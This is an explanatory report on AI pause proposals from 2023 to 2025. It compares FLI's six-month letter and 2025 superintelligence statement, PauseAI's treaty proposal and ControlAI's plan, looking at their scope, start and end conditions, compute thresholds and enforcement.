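# Conditional and unconditional demands to halt AI development, 2023 to 2025

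## The four demands and the terms needed to compare them

Proposals to halt artificial intelligence (AI) development would have companies or governments stop some of the work on the most capable AI systems, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. They entered wide public debate in March 2023, within weeks of the release of OpenAI's large language model GPT-4. Supporters cite dangers ranging from job losses and concentrated power to loss of human control over AI and human extinction. Sceptics doubt that such dangers are near, or that anyone could enforce a halt on rival companies and countries.

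Three organisations issued four such demands between 2023 and 2025. All four call for immediate action, but they differ on which work should stop, for how long, and what anyone would have to show before it could resume.

### Chronology

The first demand came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from new technologies. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems stronger than GPT-4, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. According to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations.

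PauseAI, a campaign with volunteers in more than 15 countries, also started in 2023 and addresses its demands to governments. PauseAI (2024) calls for every member state of the United Nations to sign a treaty against training AI systems beyond the level of GPT-4 "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. It also calls for individual countries, above all the United States, to act immediately. The proposal is a web page that the campaign revises from time to time. The wording above comes from the version of 9 October 2024. The version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025), has a different headline that includes the word "temporary".

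In October 2024 ControlAI, another non-profit, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for policymakers. Wood (2024), in *The Narrow Path*, names Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, as the plan's lead author. The plan has three phases, called Safety, Stability and Flourishing. The first phase aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) for 20 years, and countries would adopt its measures immediately.

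FLI issued another demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. The statement is a single sentence of about 30 words that calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it: scientific consensus and public support. It is not addressed to anyone, but Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes it as aimed at companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta.

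When the second FLI text appeared, Greg Otto, editor-in-chief of the news site CyberScoop, noted that the leading companies had not heeded the 2023 request. FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI have meanwhile drawn closer in public, and all three have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

### Dates and signatures

Both FLI texts carry dates earlier than their appearance in the news. The page of the 2023 letter is dated 22 March, but Fortune (2023) reported the letter as news on 29 March. FLI says in its FAQ that it had circulated the letter under embargo and that somebody shared it on social media too early, which may account for part of the gap. FLI's list of open letters dates the 2025 statement 22 September 2025, a month before the release date of 22 October given in the Future of Life Institute's October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Press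 reports from 22 October agree with the newsletter. The online copy of the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is dated 27 March 2026, although its first word is "Today" and it announces the launch.

Signature counts also need a date. Fortune counted more than 1,100 names on the 2023 letter on 29 March 2023. *FLI Open Letters*, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), showed 31,810 on 30 May 2026, and the letter's own page showed the same figure on 3 August 2026. Some of the earliest names were false. FLI blamed malicious entries made before the official launch and reported that it had since tightened its checks.

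The signatory counts for the 2025 statement are harder to reconcile. On the day of release, AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories and Fortune (2025) more than 1,000, while an FLI post that evening claimed over 15,000. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, soon afterwards reported over 50,000, and FLI's October newsletter gave "over 65,000" in its headline but "almost 65,000" in its text. The Future of Life Institute's list of letters showed 134,015 on 12 February 2026 and the same number on 3 August. Yet the statement's dedicated website, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, showed only 71,390 on 26 July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Growth cannot explain this difference, because the website's July count is little more than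 half the list's February count. The two pages probably count different things, and the lower figure is safer to cite because it comes with a partial breakdown.

PauseAI's proposal and *A Narrow Path* are policy documents without a comparable list of signatories, so signature counts are not enough to rank the four demands by support.

### Basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Computers set these numbers in a **training run**, adjusting them repeatedly using huge quantities of text or other data so that the model gets better at its task. A **frontier model** is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but no longer is, and a limit fixed at "GPT-4" covers a growing share of new models over time.

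Developers cannot know exactly how capable a model will be before they train it, so proposals for a halt often measure the amount of computation used in training instead. The unit is the **FLOP**, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLI's FAQ describes the total computation in a training run as "a good proxy" for the power of the resulting model and suggests that a pause could apply above some threshold. PauseAI uses 10^25 FLOP as one of its markers. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years for a run of that size, while ten thousand such chips working together without loss of efficiency would need less than twelve days. The proxy becomes less reliable over time because, as PauseAI points out, a new algorithm can make training much more efficient, so a later model may reach a given ability with far fewer operations.

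**Alignment** is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. A model can be highly capable but badly aligned, and much of the fear behind the four demands is about such models.

The scope of a ban on **superintelligence** depends on how the term is defined. On the website of the 2025 statement, FLI describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which FLI described in its 2023 FAQ as AI that is competitive with the best humans at almost any task. The press release that Hardin prepared for the statement has a looser definition, with "most cognitive tasks". This report uses the website's definition.

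Miotti's September 2026 opinion piece, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity "and which no human can control". This makes uncontrollability part of the definition. Nobody could then show that a superintelligence is controllable, because a controllable system would not count as one. FLI's description refers only to performance and leaves open whether a superintelligence could be controlled.

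A **warning shot** is a visible AI incident or research finding that falls short of an irreversible catastrophe and is clear enough to make governments act before one happens. The term excludes accidents that only engineers notice and disasters from which nobody recovers.

### What "conditional" leaves open

The 2025 statement is a single sentence, but descriptions of it vary. FLI calls it a prohibition, the Center for AI Safety a moratorium, and Castanet a ban "unless some conditions are met". Stuart Russell, who signed it, said in the press release that it "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In his view, it merely requires adequate safety measures for a dangerous technology. Calling the demand "conditional" would not settle the disagreement, because conditions can apply to a halt at more than one point.

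The **start condition** of a halt is whatever must happen before it begins; "now" means that nothing further has to happen. The **scope** is the activity the halt forbids, such as all training above a certain size, or only the building of superintelligence. The **end condition** is whatever must happen before the work may resume, such as a date, a scientific finding, a vote or an official approval. Somebody also has to judge whether a condition holds, and a proposal can define the condition precisely without specifying who judges it.

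Suppose a town council closes a bridge and will reopen it when an inspector certifies that it is sound. The closure starts unconditionally, because the council doesn't wait for anything to happen first, but its end is conditional on the certificate. Its scope could be all traffic or only lorries. Here the inspector decides when the bridge can reopen, but the council could have kept that decision for itself or given it to the residents.

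The council could also have left the bridge open and promised to close it if the inspector found a dangerous crack. Some AI proposals likewise call for a halt only if a sign of danger appears. The Existential Risk Observatory has proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which states would pause AI once government-backed AI safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable. Several AI companies have a similar clause in their own policies, which, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, set out when a developer would halt development or deployment because its safeguards are insufficient.

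When a safety assessment is late or inconclusive, a halt with an end condition stays in force, while a halt with a start condition does not begin. The first therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to resume development, and the second puts it on those who want to stop. Because AI's risks are hard to measure, this choice may matter more than the exact test either side proposes.

A start condition also differs from the political groundwork that a halt would need. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes list five things that must be in place before a pause can happen, including a visible public mandate, enough agreement among elites and a technical framework ready for use. They describe how hard it is to get governments to act, but do not advise governments to wait until all five are in place.

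### Necessary and sufficient end conditions

An end condition can be necessary or sufficient. A **necessary** condition must hold before the halt can end, so if work has resumed (R), the condition has been met (C), or R → C. A **sufficient** condition ends the halt once it holds, so if the condition is met, work resumes, or C → R. Everyday language blurs the two, and a small change in a demand's wording can change whether meeting the condition is enough to end the halt.

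| Notice at the bridge | When the closure begins | Earliest reopening | What guarantees reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Closed for exactly six months" | Now | After six months | The date |
| "Closed for at least six months" | Now | After six months | Nothing |
| "Not to be reopened before an inspection" | Now | After an inspection | Nothing |
| "Closed until the inspector certifies it, then open" | Now | On certification | The certificate |
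| "Open unless the inspector finds a dangerous crack" | On such a finding | Not stated | Nothing |

"At least six months" and "not before an inspection" only set minimums. After six months, the council could keep the bridge closed for another year without breaking its word. The inspection notice is even weaker if read literally, because an inspection that finds the bridge about to collapse would satisfy it. People usually mean an inspection with a good result, but even then the council could refuse to reopen the bridge because it lacks money or because residents now prefer the quiet.

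The word "until" is less clear. Most drivers who read "closed until inspected" would expect to cross soon after a successful inspection, although the phrase does not strictly promise it. "Until" also tends to suggest that the condition will eventually be met. Da Rui and Fournes avoid this suggestion when they write that humanity should not build superintelligent systems "until or unless" it knows how to keep them safe, which allows that it may never know.

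End conditions also differ in what they depend on. A **time-based pause** ends after a set period, regardless of what anyone has learned in the meantime. **Evidence-based resumption** means that halted work restarts because someone has produced specified evidence of safety. A public vote belongs to neither type. It may be a good reason to continue or end a halt, but it doesn't test whether the work is safe. A single proposal can combine a minimum period, a safety finding and a vote, and each element then needs to be interpreted separately.

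These distinctions raise two questions about the four demands. The first is whether someone who wants AI development to halt now must assume that no warning shot will come before a catastrophe. If so, every visible but survivable incident weakens the case for the demand. The second is whether the demand allows evidence-based resumption, and whether any evidence would oblige those who imposed the halt to lift it. A developer who wanted to comply would need to check the exact wording of each text to learn what evidence to produce and whom to convince.

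## A pause with a minimum length: the six-month letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calls on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The request appears twice, at the top and again after the argument for it. The rest of the text, about two pages without the signatures, gives reasons for the pause and lists work to do during it.

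### The request, clause by clause

The signatories asked the labs to pause "immediately", with no start condition such as an accident, a worrying test result or a new law. "At least 6 months" sets only a minimum, so a lab that resumed after six months would have fully complied.

The pause would be narrow in scope, and the Future of Life Institute says in its FAQ that AI research in general and products already on the market would not be affected. The letter asks developers to focus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy, among other things. This advice is in tension with the limit on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, because making GPT-4 much more accurate might well produce such a system.

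The letter does not say how to measure "more powerful". The Future of Life Institute's FAQ suggested a threshold of computation but gave no number, and labs could not look it up because OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy brief the institute published on 12 April, relies on an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch. He estimated that GPT-4 took roughly 700 per cent more computation than the next closest model, or about eight times as much. If this estimate was right, most other developers could have kept training larger models for some time without reaching the threshold, and the pause would have bound OpenAI first.

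The letter also called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". According to the FAQ, everyone had to join because FLI believed that the leading companies would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a joint public promise would relieve that pressure. The letter doesn't say whether one lab should stop if the others refuse, or who would verify the pause.

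On verification, the April brief argues that computation is easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms, because training a model like GPT-4 takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and the supply chain for those chips is highly centralised. FLI therefore wanted governments to monitor the use of data centres, and it wanted chips with built-in software that could alert regulators to an unauthorised training run. Governments had yet to build these systems, so a voluntary pause in March 2023 would have relied largely on the companies' word.

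The last clause says that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs do not pause quickly. This part of the demand does have a start condition, but that condition is the labs' failure to pause, not a sign of danger. FLI did not define "quickly", name a government or say how long the moratorium should last.

### From "at some point" to "now"

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took its argument about timing from OpenAI. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement of OpenAI's strategy, said that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast the computation used for new models grows. FLI quoted the sentence in full and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

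Neither OpenAI nor FLI gave a test for recognising the point when it came, so OpenAI could always maintain that it lay ahead. FLI argued that it had arrived because labs were racing to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control, and the newest systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. It cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, among other sources, for the second claim.

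"We agree" overstates how close the two positions were, however, because FLI changed the date and also asked for a pause, which is a stronger demand. A developer could satisfy OpenAI's sentence without pausing, either by having an outside body review its plans before training or by letting its models grow more slowly.

OpenAI also had a reason not to stop. It planned to release successively stronger systems and learn from how people used them, and it reported that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. On that view, a company that paused would learn less about safety as well as lose revenue. But OpenAI also expected that developers would probably need to slow down together at "critical junctures", so the two sides disagreed mainly about whether spring 2023 was one.

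The blog Astral Codex Ten had already attacked the vagueness of OpenAI's promise. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* likens OpenAI to an oil company that intends to behave impeccably about the climate at some unspecified later date. Even with honest intentions, such a company might wait for a final proof of crisis that never comes, because its profits depend on waiting. A demand for an immediate pause avoids this problem, but its supporters must persuade people who don't yet see a crisis.

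### The missing end condition

Two passages in the letter look like conditions for resuming work. The first is the principle that developers should build powerful AI systems only once "we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. This confidence must be well justified, and it must be stronger for systems with greater potential effects. Under the second, labs and independent experts should spend the pause writing and adopting shared safety protocols, supervised by outside auditors. Any system that follows the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

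Neither passage mentions the end of the pause. If six months had passed with the protocols half written, training could have restarted under the request but not under the principle. FLI never connected the two with a sentence such as "the pause continues until the protocols are ready", so a lab in a hurry could have argued, with some justification, that it was free to restart once the six months were over.

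Even if the principle is read as a necessary condition, it doesn't specify who "we" are. The letter says that society must not leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", but it doesn't say who should make them. The standard of proof is also unclear. FLI's footnote to "beyond a reasonable doubt" cites as precedent the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but those principles only require that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk".

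FLI's own restatements over the next three weeks did not settle the matter.

| FLI text | Wording on length | When training could restart |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, 22 March 2023 | "at least 6 months" | Not before six months; nothing further stated |
| FAQ, 31 March 2023 | "for 6 months" | After six months |
| *Policymaking in the Pause*, 12 April 2023 | "until they have protocols in place" | Once the protocols ensure safety beyond a reasonable doubt |

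The April wording supplies the missing link and makes the pause depend on evidence rather than time. But the same brief also describes the request as a pause of at least six months, and its conclusion refers to a "six month window". FLI's staff had probably always hoped the protocols would come first and thought six months was the least time the protocols could take. But thousands of people had already signed the version without the link.

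The favourite precedent of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, fits the April wording better than the letter's. Scientists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, because of possible hazards. The conference prohibited some experiments and drew up rules under which others could proceed. In FLI's account, these rules allowed research to resume, and the length of the halt played no part.

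### What the time was for

The brief recommends that governments take seven steps: require outside auditing and certification for some AI systems, control access to large amounts of computation, set up national AI agencies, make developers liable for harm, act against leaks of models, fund more safety research, and set standards for identifying AI-generated content.

Under two of these, a company would need a comprehensive risk assessment before it could use large amounts of specialised computation, and a certificate from an accredited auditor before it could deploy a high-risk system. To get the certificate, it would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks and disclose any that remained. Such requirements can block one company's system while allowing another's, and they can be permanent. The pause was meant to apply to the whole field while governments put these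 requirements in place.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended that any new national AI laboratories reserve at least a quarter of their resources for technical safety. According to FLI, private investors put nearly 100 billion dollars into AI in 2022, while only about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on making it safe and aligned. FLI conceded that the second figure was probably a lower bound.

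FLI conceded in its FAQ that the governance work "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and in the brief that governments might not finish in that time. It argued that a pause would still "hold the moving target still" while governments laid the foundations, and that the public demand could channel political will towards the slower work.

The concession weakens another of FLI's answers. To critics who feared that other countries would catch up, FLI replied in its FAQ that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by building a system that may be uncontrollable. The first reply works for a six-month pause but becomes less convincing with each additional month. If the pause had lasted until the rules were ready, FLI would have had to rely on the second reply alone, which convinces only people who already think the danger is serious. The words "at least" allowed the letter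 to appeal both to people who wanted a short pause and to people who wanted a long one, but they would have disagreed about whether to continue after six months.

### Yudkowsky's objection: too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refused to sign, although MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, did. In an article that TIME published on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky called a six-month moratorium better than none and praised those who had signed. He thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little to deal with it.

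FLI worried about systems that compete with humans, while Yudkowsky worried about later systems that would be smarter than any human. He expected that building one under anything like current conditions would kill everyone on Earth. He thought a lab could cross a decisive threshold without noticing, an idea related to his earlier essay on why AI may have no fire alarm. He also argued that engineers normally learn from failures, but that nobody would survive the first serious failure of such a system.

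From this he derived a much longer timetable. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023. Making superhuman intelligence safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everybody, could in his view take at least half as long, or 30 years. The figure is a rough analogy and he offered no calculation for it, but his case against six months would hold even if the true figure were three years. He added that he would support a six-month moratorium if it were part of a plan for survival, but that no such plan existed. PauseAI has also criticised the six-month term.

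Yudkowsky's alternative was a moratorium on new large training runs that would be "indefinite and worldwide". Governments would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) on which companies train their models, track every GPU sold, and cap the computation anyone may use for training. They would lower the cap as more efficient algorithms made it possible to train equally capable models with less computation. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement and even at some risk of nuclear war. In a note of 31 March, he denied having proposed a nuclear first strike and said he meant that the countries in the agreement should not back down if the other country threatened to retaliate.

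He ruled out exceptions for governments and armed forces. The only exemption he considered was for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and kept below the level at which it could talk or plan. He would have dropped even that if it complicated the proposal.

Yudkowsky did not specify an end to the halt in his article. "Indefinite" does not mean "permanent", however, and he wrote that humanity could in principle survive creating something much smarter than itself, given precision, preparation and new scientific insights. These are necessary conditions in outline, but he did not describe what the insights would have to demonstrate, or who would decide whether the preparation was good enough. His text is therefore hardly more definite than the letter about what evidence would end the halt, although a reader of the letter could at least expect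 an answer by the autumn.

### The case for asking for less

A short pause needs fewer people to agree on fewer things. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked a handful of companies to pause one activity, which they could have done without a treaty or a new law. Supporting the request also did not require believing that AI would cause extinction. The letter mentions propaganda and job losses alongside the loss of control, and FLI openly accepted that its signatories disagreed on some points. Somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent can reasonably support six months of caution, but would have to reject a policy that accepts some risk of nuclear war.

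Readers quickly took up this last point on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who work on AI risk, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's article. One commenter thought that the plan made sense for someone almost certain of doom but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance below 20 per cent, as the commenter believed most experts did. Much of the disagreement about how long a pause should last depends on this probability, which could not be established from either text.

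The forum's readers also disagreed about tactics. One expected the article to damage the field's credibility with people who were sympathetic but still wanted to use AI. Another replied that extreme demands can increase support for moderate groups working on the same cause, in which case Yudkowsky might have been helping FLI. A third sent the article to four friends outside the field. One friend favoured slowing AI down drastically, and another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. This is weak evidence for either side, as the commenter admitted.

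Yudkowsky's best answer to the tactical case is about honesty. He wrote that people hearing of the danger for the first time deserve to know how bad things are and should not be told that six months will fix it. FLI had not promised that it would, but asking for six months does suggest a problem that takes about six months to solve. FLI admitted in its FAQ that the work would take longer, but far fewer people probably read the FAQ than the letter.

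### When the six months were over

No lab paused, and no government imposed the moratorium that the letter had proposed as a fallback. By 30 May 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023) reported "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and said that competition had, if anything, intensified.

On 22 September, six months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued a press release titled *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The title implies a fixed term, but the letter had asked for a pause of at least six months, and none had begun. FLI pointed to a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, was less impressed. He saw plenty of talk and photo opportunities but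 no new laws, and no commitment from any major company to reveal its training data.

In the release, FLI called for compulsory registration of large computing resources, audits, and deployment licences that developers could get only by proving their systems safe, secure and ethical. It did not ask for another six months. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that leaders needed the ability to halt development "when it becomes dangerous". Taken on its own, that phrase describes a halt that would begin only once there were signs of danger, whereas the letter's wording was "that point is now".

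Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told the news site Semafor that he had never expected an immediate pause (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). His main aim had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, when many feared being taken for Luddites. By that measure, he considered the letter an overwhelming success.

It is easy to doubt an aim announced after the stated one has failed. Hours before the letter's release, Tegmark recorded a podcast about it. According to *Summary*, a digest of the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum, he saw a coordinated global pause as the only chance for the necessary changes. He could have believed this without expecting a pause to happen. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another signatory, also said in FLI's release that he had backed the letter to make experts' fears known and see how people responded.

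Tegmark's account still weakens the argument from achievability. Yudkowsky had also written, in his note of 31 March, that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal. Neither man expected to get what he asked for, and neither the modest request nor the drastic one led to a pause. The letter's moderation may have attracted a large and varied list of signatories, which in turn drew the attention of politicians and the press.

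In the same interview Tegmark proposed introducing safety standards first, which he expected to cause a pause, whereas the letter had asked for a pause in which to write the standards. He wanted an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which does not let a company sell a medicine until it has convinced experts that the benefits outweigh the risks. A developer that needed longer to show that a system was safe would have to wait longer. Albergotti objected that a system has to exist before anyone can test it, and that by then it may be too late. Tegmark answered that governments also regulate dangerous research inside biological laboratories, before there is any product to approve.

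GPT-4, the threshold FLI set in March 2023, is now far behind the frontier. OpenAI and several competitors have trained many stronger models. GPT-5, which Yudkowsky's article discussed as something people might still choose not to build, came out in August 2025. A lab that adopted the letter's wording today would have to stop almost all its frontier training, but it could keep selling the stronger models it already has, because the letter didn't ask anyone to withdraw finished systems.

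## A pause until safety is shown: PauseAI's treaty proposal

PauseAI's proposal of October 2024 set the threshold for a pause at GPT-4, as the Future of Life Institute had done, but did not include the six-month period. Under the proposed treaty, a lab could resume work only by satisfying an international agency.

### Permits for training and release

PauseAI wants the treaty to come out of the AI safety summits, a series of meetings between governments that began in Britain in autumn 2023. The treaty would create an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would approve large training runs and the release of finished models, and it would hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research.

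Developers would need approval for any training run above a certain size, and PauseAI suggests one billion parameters as an example. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, already had about 1.5 billion. A stricter rule would cover general-purpose systems that have more than 10^12 parameters, use more than 10^25 FLOP of training, or are expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Developers could train those only if "their safety can be guaranteed". Because the second parameter limit is a thousand times the first, many models would need approval without falling under the stricter rule. PauseAI doesn't specify what the developers of those models would have to show.

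A developer with a permit to train a model could release it only after independent testers had attacked it to look for dangerous capabilities, a practice called red-teaming, and found none. PauseAI adds that nobody should rely fully on such tests. Its article *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* lists manipulating humans, planning strategically and writing code as examples of dangerous capabilities. Taken literally, the rule would keep almost every current chatbot off the market, since they can write code. It would also block a superhuman system shown to be safe. PauseAI presumably means capabilities strong enough to do serious harm, but it doesn't specify how strong that is.

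The ban would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. PauseAI chose measurable tests over a definition of "narrow" because a very powerful narrow model might develop general abilities. Its example is an image generator good enough to produce pictures of working computer code.

PauseAI's *FAQ* says that almost all existing AI would stay legal, that current models are not an existential threat, and that most of the next ones probably won't be either. The treaty would therefore block many models that PauseAI does not consider existential threats, on the grounds that further scaling will eventually produce one that is. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, a guide to enforcement, describes a pause more narrowly, as an international ban on creating superintelligence. The two descriptions are consistent if the training limits are a safety margin around superintelligence,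 but developers would still have to obey the wider rule.

### How the proposal changed

Four months later PauseAI had rewritten the headline, one of the tests and the route to a treaty.

| | 9 October 2024 | 4 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | "Temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems" |
| Size tests | 10^12 parameters or 10^25 FLOP | 10^12 parameters or 10^25 FLOP |
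| Capability test | Expected to exceed GPT-4 | Expected to exceed 86% on MMLU |
| Route to a treaty | A summit, then signature by every UN member | A new, fast process that no single country can veto |
| If alignment is unsolvable | Never allow the training | Never allow the training |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. A score is easier to check than a general comparison with GPT-4, but the new test is hardly more lenient, because GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in OpenAI's technical report. Both versions also depend on predicting what a model will be able to do before it is trained, which PauseAI concedes is hard. It keeps a capability test anyway, to catch small models that turn out to be dangerous.

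The change of route addresses the problem that any government can hold up a treaty that every UN member has to sign. By February 2025, PauseAI had concluded that the summits were producing nothing binding and that normal treaty-making might take too long. It now wanted a process that no single country could veto, but it also called the involvement of the United States and China "crucial", which in practice gives each of them something close to a veto. It did not describe a procedure that would meet both requirements.

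An outside database quotes several passages from a version dated 5 April 2026. In these, PauseAI calls the agency the AI Safety Agency and would let a "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if the system is safe. The countries could object to the system's instructions or to the values its makers built into it. PauseAI gives no number for "sufficiently large" in that passage. Because the veto applies to deployment, a developer might be allowed to train a system but never be allowed to use it.

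The word "temporary" has lasted. In a 2026 build of its website, PauseAI still summarised the proposal as a temporary pause.

### Why a limit of 10^25 FLOP catches GPT-4

The 2024 proposal was meant to stop systems more powerful than GPT-4, but its limit on computation would have stopped GPT-4 too. Epoch AI, in *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4* (2025), estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. Divided by the limit, this gives

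2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 10^25 = 2.1,

or about twice the permitted amount.

Epoch AI labels the estimate low-precision, but the true figure would have to be less than half as large for GPT-4 to fall within the limit. PauseAI says OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which allows a rough check. If each chip performed 10^14 useful operations per second, together they would perform 2.5 × 10^18 per second, exceed the limit after about 46 days and reach Epoch AI's total after about 97. The speed is an assumption, but the Future of Life Institute's policy brief also describes chips running for months.

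The ban covers any model that exceeds even one of the limits. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, well below the limit of 10^12, but Epoch AI estimates that its training used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the limit of 10^25. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. The largest estimate, for xAI's Grok-3, was 46 times the limit.

Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models exceeded the limit. Where developers publish too little, it often infers computation from test scores, and these estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP by this method, but with an error of that size the true figure could be about 0.7 × 10^25, under the limit. An agency judging from outside would face many such cases and would need access to developers' own records to settle them.

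The factor-of-two mismatch probably has little practical effect, because frontier models surpassed GPT-4 long ago. But it makes the 2024 text contradict its own headline, because a company that repeated GPT-4's training exactly would have needed a guarantee of safety even though its model would have been no more powerful than GPT-4. The 2025 headline removes the contradiction by no longer mentioning GPT-4.

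A fixed compute limit can also become outdated as more models exceed it. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 if trends continued. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or raise their thresholds. This is a problem for the European Union's AI Act, which uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks" but lets companies keep building them. Under an effective ban, the number of models above the limit would stop growing, and raising the limit would allow the systems the ban was meant to stop.

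PauseAI has the opposite problem, because better algorithms make models below the limit more capable. Under MIRI's *Summary* of a draft international agreement, a technical body would update the thresholds to account for such changes. In an emergency, its director-general could change key thresholds for up to thirty days without approval from an executive council. The 2024 and 2025 versions of PauseAI's proposal contain no comparable procedure and rely on the capability test.

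### Chips, power and inspections

PauseAI argues, as the Future of Life Institute does, that a pause could be enforced because only a few companies supply AI chips. According to PauseAI, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of those chips. Governments could require chip designers to install firmware (the built-in software that runs a chip) that stops the chip after a set amount of use unless the owner has a licence. One authority would issue the licences and hold the cryptographic keys. PauseAI thinks such firmware could be ready within a year.

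PauseAI lists ten methods for detecting violations, taken from the paper *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, each with a weakness. Satellites can find a data centre by its heat, but less easily if it is underground. Electricity use can reveal a large cluster unless other heavy users nearby hide it, and customs records miss chips made domestically. Inspectors could visit data centres, chip factories and AI companies, but only with the host country's consent. Owners might disable the tracking in their chips or modify the firmware. PauseAI therefore wants to combine methods and reward whistleblowers.

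The supply chain may not stay so concentrated. PauseAI notes that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC already makes AI chips without ASML's best machines, although it is about three years behind and many of its chips are faulty. Software is even harder to control because people can copy it. PauseAI would restrict the publication of more efficient training methods and suggests enforcing this the way states enforce bans on child abuse images.

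A pause would become harder to enforce as computing power got cheaper. At PauseAI's figure of $10,000 per chip, GPT-4's 25,000 chips cost $250 million. The campaign quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who points out that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If this continued during a pause, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. The same computing power would cost about $16 million after ten years and about $1 million after twenty, not counting any gains from better algorithms. PauseAI expects that somebody will one day be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less.

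Belrose worries that suddenly ending the pause would release all this stored-up computing power at once and cause a dangerous jump in capabilities. PauseAI replies that nobody should lift the pause before safe AI is possible, whatever the hardware, and that governments should also pause relevant improvements in computing. Refusing to lift the pause doesn't help against someone who trains a model in secret on cheap hardware. Pausing improvements in computing does, but it extends the halt from a few companies' training runs to chip design and the publication of algorithms. A pause with no fixed length would probably have to grow in scope the longer it lasted.

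Countries that broke the treaty would face economic sanctions and, "in extreme cases", possibly military intervention. Like Yudkowsky, PauseAI came to this conclusion because a treaty that one country can ignore gives the others a reason to leave.

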